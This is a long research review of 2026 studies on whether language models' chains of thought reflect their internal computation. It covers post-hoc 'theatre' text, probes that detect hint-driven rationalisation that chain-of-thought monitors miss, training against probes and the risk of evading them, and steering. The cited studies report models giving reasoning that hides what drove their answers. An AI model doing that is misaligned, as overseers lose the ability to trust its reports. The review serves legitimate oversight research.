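Researchers have to locate the model's commitment to an answer before they can say that text comes after it, and studies use different rules to do so. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, place it at the first step where the model, when forced to answer, answers correctly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also requires every later forced answer to be correct.

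Suppose a chain of thought has six steps, and the answers forced after each step are right, wrong, wrong, right, right and right. Under Parekh and Goyal's rule, the model commits at step 1, with five steps left. Under the stricter rule, it commits at step 4, with two left. The choice of rule matters in practice because, in the experiments with the stricter rule, models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, became less accurate when interrupted partway through the reasoning, and mostly committed near the end.

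The models may have been undecided during that dip in the middle, or the interruption may have confused them. Boppana and colleagues saw a similar drop when they forced answers from two of the smaller models trained on R1's output, and suggest that the models may have relied too heavily on whatever they were calculating when interrupted. The strict rule could therefore place commitment too late, and the lenient one may count a lucky guess.

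*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for a jump in confidence instead. It measures the model's confidence in its final answer after each step, on a scale where 0 is its confidence with no chain of thought and 1 is its confidence with the full chain. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of competition mathematics problems, most values were close to 0 or 1. The largest single-step increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and a significant part of the text came after that step. These answers seem to have become predictable quite suddenly, even on problems that require calculation.

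In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared text and activations at every step, using nine models and seven reasoning benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activation into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% for one model on a planning task to 91.6% for another on a knowledge-heavy test.

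The figure doesn't fully support the abstract's claim that most of the mismatches come from text written after the model had settled on its answer. A step counts as a mismatch if the activations favour the answer before the text contains it, but also if the text contains the answer and the activations don't favour it. The second kind could arise when a model lists the correct option among others. Both measures also track only the correct answer, so a model that settles early on a wrong one counts as uncommitted.

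Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was "confabulated steps", where the probability of the answer hardly changes. Only 1.4% were "premature convergence", where the model locks onto the answer at least two steps before the text states it. 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence. Agreement was lower on tasks where the chain of thought improved accuracy more (r = −0.42), though this correlation depended heavily on the planning task. If a model needs its text to find the answer, it can't have settled on that answer before writing, so some of the disagreement on those tasks probably comes from how the study measured commitment.

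The experiments on the text are more convincing. Replacing the text of confabulated steps with other material lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. The steps identified as confabulated do seem to matter less for the final answer, whether or not that answer was already fixed inside the model.

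### Answers that follow a hint

A probe can also be trained to detect why a model gave its answer, if researchers can label the examples. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to detect whether a hint had influenced the answer. They asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once for each option, with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a tag that marked the option as correct.

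Suppose a model answers A without a hint. When a hint names B, the response is "motivated" if the model switches to B and "resistant" if it stays with A. When the hint names A and the model still answers A, the response is "aligned". Motivated and aligned responses are hard to tell apart from the text because both end in the hinted answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only responses whose chain of thought didn't mention the hint, according to a keyword filter.

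They compared their probes with a monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt with the hint, the whole chain of thought and the answer. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen motivated response a higher score than a randomly chosen response of the other kind. Guessing gives 50%. A probe that read the activations before the model had written a word did about as well as the monitor. A probe at the end of the chain of thought did clearly better than the monitor for two of the models and slightly better for the third, Llama-3.1-8B.

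In a harder test, the early probe had to distinguish motivated responses from both other kinds before the reasoning began, and it reached an AUC between 65% and 82%. This makes it useful as a warning, but far too unreliable to establish whether an individual response is motivated.

The label "motivated" records only that the answer changed between two runs, not how the model reasoned in either. A probe could learn to predict the label from how difficult the question is for the model, or from whether the hint names an option the model would otherwise have judged wrong. Either would be information about the network, and could exist before any rationalisation. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the behaviour.

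Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. In Qwen-3-8B, on knowledge questions where the hint was an expert's opinion, probes at layer 20 were 99% accurate at the start of the chain of thought. Accuracy fell towards chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

At the end of the reasoning, probes could recover the hint well even when the model had not followed it. This counts against the explanation that the late rise came from the probe reading the answer the model was about to give, which in many responses was the hinted one. The probes read one token at a time, so the dip in the middle doesn't show that the model had lost the hint. The network could still retrieve the hint from the prompt through attention. None of these chains of thought mentioned the hint,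 so the transcript gives no sign of this pattern.

### Controls and better readers

A successful probe doesn't establish whether the network uses the information, or whether the researcher needed the activations to get it. Program C stores a parity variable that it never uses, which shows why probing alone can't settle whether information is used. Finding out whether the activations were needed depends on choosing the right comparison.

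One common check is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the property they are studying. For example, they might assign each word an arbitrary label and use it every time that word appears. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real task may come more from memorisation than from anything the network represents.

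Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy was 28.2%, no better than chance. They take this as evidence that their main probe reads information out of the network and doesn't work out the answers by itself. The control doesn't quite show that, because even a probe powerful enough to solve the questions would fail on new ones after training on random labels, which give it nothing to learn. The result does make an error in the testing procedure less likely.

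A more informative test compares the probe with a reader given the same text but not the model's activations, as Zur and colleagues did with Gemma. The text and the weights determine the activations, so a probe can only add information that is hard to get from the text without the weights.

A probe should be compared with the best possible reader of the text. If a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, someone who knows the correct answers can predict the model's answer 90% of the time without reading its reasoning or looking inside it. Boppana and colleagues told their monitor not to solve the questions and to reply "N/A" when in doubt. These instructions make sense for measuring what the text reveals about the model's choice, but they guarantee a large gap between the probe and the monitor at the start, when there is no text to read. Questions that the model gets wrong would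 be a better test, because a probe that predicted the particular mistake in advance would be detecting something about the model that a well-informed reader couldn't guess.

Both monitors were also small, fast models. GPT-5-nano might miss a strained argument that a stronger model would notice, especially one able to solve the problem and see that the hint was wrong. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations did not improve the predictions of much stronger models, although the task there was to predict the effect of an edit. Mirtaheri and Belkin's results therefore show an advantage over one particular monitor, but not how much a better one could have found in the same text.

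### Training a model against a probe

If a probe can detect text written after an answer is already available, developers could use the probe to train models to write less of it. Parekh and Goyal developed a method for this called ProFIL. They divided a model's reasoning into steps, used forced answering to find the first step after which the answer was correct, and labelled every later step "theatre". They then trained an attention probe to recognise these later steps.

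During reinforcement learning, the model generated several responses to each problem. A fixed copy of the original model processed each response, and the probe scored that copy's activations. If the average score was too high, the response received no reward, even when its answer was correct.

The effect was clearest on programming problems, where the share of responses the probe classed as theatre fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, or from 35 to 10 of the 131 test problems. Training with a length penalty instead shortened the reasoning but raised the share of theatre to 37.4%. On school mathematics, the reported reduction of about 100% was a drop from three responses in 500 to none.

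Parekh and Goyal report equal or better accuracy in all four domains they tested, but their programming figure is the best result during training. At the end of training, the ProFIL model solved 24 of the 131 programming problems and the ordinary model solved 28. Under their rule, a response that never reaches a correct answer contains no theatre, so additional failures could reduce the measured theatre. But the ProFIL model's four additional failures can't account for its 25 fewer cases of theatre. Parekh and Goyal also ran each kind of training only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

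A model trained against a probe might learn to lower the probe's score without changing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. As one check, Parekh and Goyal asked GPT-4.1 to judge programming responses without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49% of the ordinary model's responses as faithful and 73% of the ProFIL model's. The conference abstract of *Drop the Act* reports the same gain of 24 percentage points but names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, so it is unclear which model did the judging. A judge also compared pairs of programming responses, and it picked the ordinary model's as having more padding for its length only 57% of the time.

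They also tested whether the original probe was still informative after training. They used forced answering to label new programming responses, and the probe perfectly separated those with theatre from those without (an AUC of 100%) before, during and after training. The probe had scored 92.8% on its original test, so the later test may have been easier, perhaps because it ranked whole responses rather than single steps.

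The unchanging copy is probably a large part of the reason. Because the probe never read the activations of the model in training, the model could lower its score only by writing different text. This makes the probe harder to evade, but it also means that the probe uses the copy to analyse transcripts and doesn't observe the trained model's internal state. To check the trained model itself, Parekh and Goyal trained a new probe on its activations. It found theatre in 6.9% of responses, close to the original probe's 7.6%, so on the programming problems at least, there was no sign that the model had kept the behaviour and hidden it from the first probe.

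## Hidden-state transitions over a reasoning trace

A probe shows what information is present at one point in a text. A series of readings along the text can also show whether the network enters a lasting state that affects what it does next. Suppose a model writes "Let me check this" and then spends ten sentences checking. If the network has switched into a checking mode, its activations should change around that sentence, stay similar while the checking continues, and help predict when the checking will end. If the sentence is only a stock phrase, the activations might return to their earlier pattern right after it.

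Researchers usually don't know which states a network has, so they infer them from hidden-state transitions, the changes in activations from one token, sentence or layer to the next. The difficulties of inferring states this way are easier to see when we know the correct states in advance.

### A login session with six known states

An informal experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B used simulated sessions on a login page. Anyone may read, but only a logged-in user may write. Three failed login attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the failure count. A session is in one of six states: logged in, locked, in breach of a rule, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. The transcript lists the events but not the state, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two.

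The experimenters ran about 4,000 sessions through the model and trained a linear probe to read the state from its activations after each event. The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that used only the words in the transcript. Sometimes the same events lead to different states depending on their order. In those cases the probe scored 80.8%, while no method that ignores order could score above 60.4%. The activations therefore held information about the order of events, not just which events had occurred.

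However, the probe couldn't read the count. In the cases where order mattered, it distinguished "two failures" from "locked" only 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy was 82% right after a second failure but fell to 10% after five to eight uneventful turns, when it mostly read "locked" instead. On a plot of these readings, the session would seem to drift into a state it had never entered.

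To find out whether the network held a wrong count, the experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the activations consistently encoded "locked", both probes should have found it. Where the original probe had been wrong, the new ones agreed only 34% of the time, even though the original had been 79% to 93% confident. The probes were most likely guessing. In this experiment the network only read the sessions and never had to act on the state, so it may still be able to count the failures by looking back at them when it needs to.

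### From sentences to a transition matrix

When nobody knows the states in advance, researchers typically infer them in five steps:

1. They split the chain of thought into sentences.
2. They save one activation per sentence, often at the last token, where attention can draw on the whole sentence.
3. They compress each activation from thousands of numbers to a few.
4. An algorithm sorts the compressed vectors into a small number of states.
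5. They estimate how often each state follows each other state. These probabilities form the transition matrix.

Suppose ten sentences have the state labels 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 3. State 2 occurs six times. It is followed by state 2 four times and by state 3 twice, so the estimated transition probabilities are 67% and 33%.

A state that follows itself with probability p lasts an average of 1/(1 − p) sentences, or 20 sentences when p is 0.95. If this state fills 30% of a long trace, shuffling the sentences reduces its average run to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 sentences, because the next sentence then has about a 30% chance of being in that state, whatever came before.

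Shuffling the sentences shows whether long runs of a state depend on sentence order or arise only because the state is common. It doesn't show what the state represents, because shuffling would also break up runs of sentences labelled by topic.

### A model with switching rules

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, applied this approach to four pairs of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a related model trained for reasoning. They compressed the activations with CEBRA, a method that learns to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors, and then fitted a switching dynamical system:

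P(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ

zₜ₊₁ = A(sₜ) · zₜ + b(sₜ) + noise

Here sₜ is the state at sentence t, zₜ is the compressed activation and T is the transition matrix. Each state has its own matrix A and vector b, which give a rule for predicting the next activation. For example, one rule might apply while the language model sets up a problem and another while it calculates. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the states from the rules and the rules from the states. The researchers chose the number of states using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

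In all four pairs, the transition probabilities were further from uniform in the reasoning model, so its current state better predicted the next one. Persistence, which features in the paper's title, differed less consistently within pairs. The average probability of staying in the same state rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair but was nearly the same for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, at 0.78 and 0.77.

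Persistence also depends on how many states the researchers fit. Suppose a state has a 0.9 chance of persisting, and someone splits it into two copies that follow the same rule and lets the process jump between them at random. The new model predicts the same activations, but each copy has only a 0.45 chance of persisting, so the average run drops from 10 sentences to 1.8. Harrasse and colleagues prove that such copies are always possible once a model has more states than it needs. The two descriptions are observationally equivalent, like Moore's counter and one-bit machine, so researchers can't tell from the data which persistence is correct.

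A comparison that fixes the number of states at five is therefore more informative. It also removes differences between right and wrong answers, because it used only school mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved. The average run was 2.86 sentences in the 14-billion-parameter base model and 8.65 in its reasoning counterpart. For the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, the averages were 2.18 and 4.73.

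### Tests of the inferred states

Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences before fitting the switching model. On the school mathematics problems, this shortened the average run in the smallest reasoning model from 6.12 to 2.14 sentences. They also compared the switching model with a single rule for the whole trace, using R², the share of variation that a model explains. The switching model's R² was 0.049 higher than the single rule's in the original order, but 0.250 lower after shuffling.

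In all six comparisons tabulated for two mathematics sets, switching rules improved predictions more for the base model than for the reasoning model. This complicates the claim that reasoning training produces a richer set of internal states.

CEBRA might also create persistence by making neighbouring sentences look alike. When the researchers retrained it on sentence pairs that weren't neighbours, persistence on the school problems fell from 0.74 to 0.50 in the 14-billion-parameter base model and from 0.82 to 0.76 in the reasoning model. Some of the measured persistence therefore came from the method, but the reasoning models still had higher persistence in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

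The researchers also tested the rules on data not used to fit them. Rules from one question set predicted activations on another better than a single rule did, at least among three of the four sets. Transfer between models worked less well. Rules from a base model explained an average of 25.1% less of the variation in its reasoning counterpart's traces than the counterpart's own rules did. In the other direction, the loss was 17.4%. The states thus generalize beyond one question set, but states that only tracked a model's writing style would too, because a model that tends to write "Wait, let me double-check" will do so on many question sets.

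In another test, the researchers kept the fitted rules but assigned them to the wrong states, which made the predictions much worse. They call this a causal intervention, but they changed their own statistical model, not the language model. The result shows that the rules differ from one another, but not that the language model uses the states.

### States that follow the text

Activations change because the text changes, so an inferred state may reflect only the topic or style of the current sentence. Harrasse and colleagues had another model label each sentence by its role, such as planning or self-checking. In the smallest reasoning model, one state contained 78% of the sentences dealing with uncertainty and 68% of those checking earlier work. They take this as evidence that the states have distinct functions, but it also means that someone could often guess the state from the sentence.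 The models in each pair wrote their own traces, so the longer runs in reasoning models may just reflect longer passages of the same kind of text.

*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, has a related problem with position. It sorted the reasoning steps of three small models into five states and estimated a transition matrix. It summarised each step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the step's token vectors, which measure how strongly the vectors vary along their main directions. But it added each step's matrix to the sum of all earlier ones, and the eigenvalues of that sum can never decrease as steps are added, so the states may largely reflect how much text the model has written.

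Yu and colleagues named the states by reading the steps in each, and supported the names with the states' average positions. States that tracked only position would also pass this check. The names also fit the order poorly. They describe the most common path as running from describing the scenario through evaluating the options to the final answer, but in their list for one model, "answer synthesis" comes third by average position and "scenario description" fourth.

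In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) used a language model to sort each reasoning step by its text into one of four categories: setup, calculation, verification or final answer. They then grouped the activations within each category into clusters they call regimes. This let them examine whether two steps in the same category tend to lead to different next steps when their regimes differ.

In one 7-billion-parameter model answering graduate-level science questions, the hidden-state regime at the end of a reasoning step helped predict the next step in ways that the current step's category alone could not. After a setup step, the chance that the next step was also setup was 35% if the first step ended in one regime and 80% if it ended in another. A third regime led to verification 98% of the time.

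Four categories leave out most of what a sentence says, though, so a closer reading of the text might have predicted them too. Chang and colleagues took each activation from the first token of a step and defined the final regime at the last layer, where the activation determines the probabilities for the next word. The regime may therefore partly reflect how the sentence begins. Some of the most extreme percentages could also come from regimes with few steps.

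Their main findings about failure use only the text categories, so anyone with the transcripts and a model to label them could obtain these findings without activations. Across four models and four question sets, traces with wrong answers moved from calculation to verification 4.1 percentage points more often than correct ones, and returned from verification to calculation 5.9 points less often.

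If the next state depends only on the current one, knowing earlier states shouldn't improve the prediction. Harrasse and colleagues found that this held for most of their reasoning-model runs. Chang and colleagues, who sorted text into four categories, got the best fit by using the previous two. Activations may carry relevant history that the four labels omit, but a more detailed set of labels might capture it too.

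### How much the activations change

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured the size of the changes instead of sorting them into states. If h(t, l) is the activation at token t and layer l, they calculate two distances:

change over time = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖

change across layers = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖

At each token, a softmax over the changes across layers gives every layer a weight. The StALT score (short for Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition) is the weighted sum of the changes over time, averaged over all tokens. For example, suppose there are two layers, with changes of 2 and 0 across layers and 10 and 5 over time. The weights are 88% and 12%, so the weighted sum for this token is 9.4.

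In reasoning models, correct answers to mathematics problems generally had higher StALT scores than wrong ones. The difference was smaller on knowledge questions and in models without reasoning training. But correct answers also tend to be shorter, and token count predicted correctness about as well as StALT did. Furuya and Tanimura tested both measures on five reasoning models, using two mathematics sets and one science set. Of these 15 comparisons, StALT had the higher AUC in five, token count had the higher AUC in eight, and two were ties. For gpt-oss-20b on the science set, the AUC was 60% for StALT and 77% for token count. In one model, StALT still predicted correctness among responses of similar length, so it isn't only a measure of length.

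The researchers also varied how much reasoning a task required by putting half or all of a worked solution into the prompt. The average score fell with half the solution but returned almost to its original level with the full solution. Scores had still fallen among both correct and wrong answers, but the average recovered because more answers were correct, and correct answers have higher scores.

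This pattern fits their view that StALT reflects internal reasoning, but the model also wrote different text in each condition. They left out the embedding layer, where changes reflect only which token comes next, but the residual stream still carries the token's identity into later layers. A trace that alternates between words and symbols could therefore score higher than one in plain prose. The score is also a single average over the whole trace, so it can't show whether the network entered a lasting state at a particular sentence.

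### Separating a state from its text

A researcher could rule out topic and style as causes of a difference in activations by appending the same chain of thought to two prompts, one with a hint and one without. Any difference between the activations at the same sentence must then come from the prompts. To compare a base model with a reasoning model, the researcher could run both on the same traces.

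Even a lasting difference wouldn't prove that the network had entered a lasting state, because the network can attend to the hint again while generating each sentence. Blocking attention to the prompt after the first few sentences would test whether the later activations hold the information themselves.

A transformer's structure also limits how we can interpret the switching model. Harrasse and colleagues predict each sentence's activation from the previous sentence's activation at the same layer, for instance layer 22 in the Llama models. But from earlier positions, a layer can use only what lower layers computed. If the text is fixed, changing the layer-22 activation in one sentence doesn't change that layer's activations in later sentences. The switching model's equation can therefore describe a regular pattern, but not a direct mechanism. A state that lasts at layer 22 must depend on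 information in lower layers or on the words the language model has written.

A second approach is to test whether the state predicts later behaviour better than the text does. As with probes, the state has to be compared with an actual reader of the text, such as Gemma in the experiment by Zur and colleagues. Harrasse and colleagues used their states to choose which of four partial solutions to continue. This beat a majority vote among complete solutions in 11 of 12 settings, and the average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The states therefore seem to carry information about later success. But a majority vote doesn't assess partial solutions, so we don't know whether a model that read the same partial texts would have chosen as well.

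The most direct test is to change the state inside the model, which Harrasse and colleagues did in two base models. Every 20 tokens, they estimated the current state, looked up the state most likely to follow it in the reasoning model, and added a vector to the residual stream to favour that state. States usually persist, so the most likely next state was probably often the current one, and the vector would then have encouraged the model to stay in it.

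The researchers used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the added vector, the smaller model solved 60% of 50 school mathematics problems at least once in eight new attempts, and the Llama model solved 46% of 30. The researchers compare these figures with a baseline of zero, which results from how they chose the problems. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight without the vector. A fair comparison would also give the unmodified model eight new attempts. Testing random vectors of the same size would show whether the vector's direction mattered.

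### Three explanations for the benefit of reasoning text

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three hypotheses about how a model reasons. The first is that a sequence of internal states carries the intermediate results, and the text reports only some of them. The second is that the model reasons through the content of the text. The third is that most of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra serial computation, in whatever form the model performs it.

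Most experiments don't separate these, because a longer chain of thought changes the text, the internal states and the amount of computation together. Wang proposes a design with six conditions, one of which is an unmodified baseline. The other five test the hypotheses as follows:

| Hypothesis | Change | Comparison | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | Alter a specific internal state | A sham change of similar cost | Only the specific change affects the reasoning |
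| Written text | Alter a relevant step in the text | Text of similar length without the relevant content | Only the relevant content affects the reasoning |
| Extra computation | Add computation without altering a specific state or step | The gains from the other two changes | Added computation recovers most of those gains |

Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots did not help in their tests, which counts against the third hypothesis. But Wang cites other work in which meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit on some tasks, so whether the hypothesis holds may depend on the task.

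Wang also ran experiments on eight groups of tasks, with a prediction for each. Methods that act on internal states did best on two groups of ordinary reasoning tasks. Text-based methods did best where the model had to follow a written plan, and extra computation did best on tasks that required a lot of search. In each of these six groups, the same type of method won for all three models, by 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. The other two groups were mixed, and neither had a clear winner.

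Another test compared the importance of internal states and text. On school mathematics problems, corrupting the text while keeping the relevant internal state did less damage than removing the state while keeping the text, by 4.9 percentage points. On questions that required a written search plan, removing the state did less damage, by 1.9 points.

This is better evidence for internal states than a transition matrix alone, because the experiment changed both of the things it compared. However, the general conclusion depends on Wang's classification of one set of mathematics problems as ordinary reasoning and another as search-heavy. Written text can affect later tokens only through the activations it produces, so showing that activations matter isn't in itself evidence that the text doesn't matter. These experiments also don't establish whether a model describes its choices correctly.

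## Changing internal states: patching and steering

A probe can read a variable that the network never uses, as with the version of Program C that stored each number's parity but ignored it. The same may be true of an answer that a probe reads before the model's reasoning begins, or of a hidden state that seems to accompany checking. To learn whether the network uses this information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the later computation changes as the description implies.

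### Swapping a value between two inputs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs a system on one input but replaces an internal value with the one it had on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example with landmarks in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activation of one component. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in", with the saved activation replacing that component's new one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component helps it recall where landmarks are.

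This doesn't show whether the component holds the city, the name of the landmark or the whole sentence, since any of these would lead to "Paris". A swap is more informative if its predicted result is one that neither input would give by itself. When Program A runs on 6 with the parity value from 7, it gives 19, which isn't its normal answer for either number, so it must hold the number and its parity separately. In Program C, a researcher can swap only the whole lookup key, and the key from 7 gives 22, the normal answer for 7.

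Swaps that should change nothing are useful too. With the parity value from 8, Program A still gives 3 for 6, because both numbers are even. Program C with the key from 8 gives 4. With a value from 7, a researcher who counted only whether the answer changed would have missed the difference between the programs. The usual score is therefore interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the system's output matches the proposed algorithm's under the same swap. He and colleagues built their certificates on swaps of this kind.

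### An edited state in a language model

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a similar test on language models. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Part of each state depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to track it.

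The researchers then changed the activation at a written state so that it represented a different state, but left the written token unchanged. If the model computes from the internal value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. A Qwen model did so on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in unrelated directions. A Mistral model did so on 93% and 94%.

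An edit could also produce the right result by pushing the model towards a particular answer. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move, and the model's answer tended to change accordingly. They also copied in the activation from a real example where the same state had led to a different result. In the first version of the task, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and gave the copied example's result 20%.

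In these runs the transcript contained one state while the model continued from another. But the models had been trained to write down every state, and in the main test the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. The experiment shows that an activation at a written token can act as a variable for the next step, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary reasoning.

### Adding a direction

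For most described choices, nobody knows which activation to swap. Researchers therefore often use steering, which adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α sets the strength. Researchers usually get v by averaging activations from two groups of examples and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) before a "yes" and (1, 1) before a "no". Then v is (2, 0). Adding v once to the "no" average gives the "yes" average, and adding it five times gives (11, 1), which may be far from any activation the network produces itself.

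The activation direction that best reveals a behaviour is not necessarily the best one for controlling it. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), steering with a difference between average activations suppressed a model's tool use much more strongly than steering with the direction from which a probe could best detect tool use.

### Steering towards the opposite answer

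In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the latest version of their study of early answers, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used steering to test whether such answers have any effect. They gave five Gemma and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions from four tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging logical deductions, judging whether an action was socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

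For each model and task, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token before the chain of thought, separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They used the difference between the two averages as both a probe and a steering direction. The probe had an AUC of 69% to 88% on logical deduction and 81% to 100% on the other tasks. Logical deduction was also the task where writing a chain of thought generally improved accuracy most, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

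The researchers then took questions a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the opposite answer. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the probe direction. Steering along the probe direction changed more answers than the random vectors did, with the clearest difference in the two largest models. But the random vectors also had a considerable effect. At high strength they changed about half the answers, as would happen if the model were guessing on yes-or-no questions. The earlier workshop abstract by Cox and colleagues reports that steering changed answers "in over 50% of cases", but that figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to random vectors.

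Some models invented premises to fit the answer they were steered towards. When a model had to judge a sentence about Lionel Messi, steering it towards "yes" made it write that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show intact reasoning, because a model that had merely broken down would not choose falsehoods that support its answer. But GPT-5-mini classified only 47 of 200 randomly sampled steered responses as having false premises that supported the answer. It classified 108 as having false premises that did not support the answer, 40 as having true premises that did not support it, and five as sound. When GPT-5-mini judged the same responses again, it gave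 the same label 81.5% of the time.

The experiment shows that the direction has a causal effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the state before the reasoning. The researchers added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer. The model may have contradicted itself about the limes because the vector was still pushing it towards "no" when it wrote its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. An even closer test would change the activations only at the last token of the prompt.

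It is similarly unclear whether the model invented the false premises to defend its answer. Cox and colleagues think the direction probably represents general concepts such as plausibility, not a specific answer. Steering with a vector that makes everything seem more plausible could separately cause a model to write that Messi plays basketball and to answer "yes".

Even when probes could detect something like an answer in advance, the written reasoning could still change the result. On the anachronism questions, probes reached an AUC of at least 98.8%, but when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with an incorrect version, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers.

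In gpt-oss-20b, the only model in the study trained to reason at length, steering changed hardly any more answers than random vectors did, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 90%. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models rely more on their written reasoning. The probe may also have read the answer from a direction the model doesn't use, or the model may have stored the answer elsewhere as well.

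### Directions that trigger backtracking

A model that writes "Wait, that can't be right" seems to have detected a possible error. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for activation directions that control this kind of backtracking in three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. GPT-4o read the models' responses to 500 tasks and labelled the passages where a model abandoned one approach for another. The researchers averaged the activations in and just before these passages and subtracted the overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding the resulting direction to the activations made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

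Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked where such a backtracking direction comes from. They ran the same reasoning texts through Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained on R1's output, then computed a direction from each model's activations. The most effective directions came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

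The base model's direction was about as effective as the reasoning model's own at making the reasoning model backtrack. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something that reasoning training later connected to backtracking. It is unclear what the direction represents. It was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it wasn't active. Ward and colleagues see it as one of several influences on backtracking.

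### A check for errors, or only the word "Wait"

A direction could increase backtracking by making the model look for mistakes, or simply by making the word "Wait" more likely. In the second case, the model may then write a correction because corrections usually follow that word.

Ward and colleagues tested the simplest version of this explanation by using the logit lens to turn their direction into token scores. The base model's direction did not noticeably raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so any effect on those words must come through the later layers. This is useful to know because steering often works by favouring particular words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, for a range of concepts, the strength of steering correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well the network's output step could already read the concept from its activations.

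Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", so their experiment can't show whether the steered model checked anything. Adding random noise also increased the count, though less than their steering direction did, and they observed that the text stayed coherent. The network may have responded to the disturbance itself, or noise may just make "Wait" more likely.

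Counting words can help identify self-correction. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 passages flagged by a keyword search, of which 94 were judged to contain genuine self-correction or recalculation. The search also covered words such as "mistake" and "recalculate". The check relied on the text, so a model's answer could already have been determined before it wrote the recalculation.

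A model can also revise its answer without writing any such word. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons in its activations without writing text. The researchers counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three steps, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option that most resembled the question. This suggests the model was rejecting superficial matches, although cases with and without reversals may also have differed in other ways.

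In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far that something broader than a word is involved. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models at the points where each proposed an answer. After each proposal, they appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the probabilities of the digits. They subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence direction. They found a second direction, for commitment, by comparing final proposals with earlier ones.

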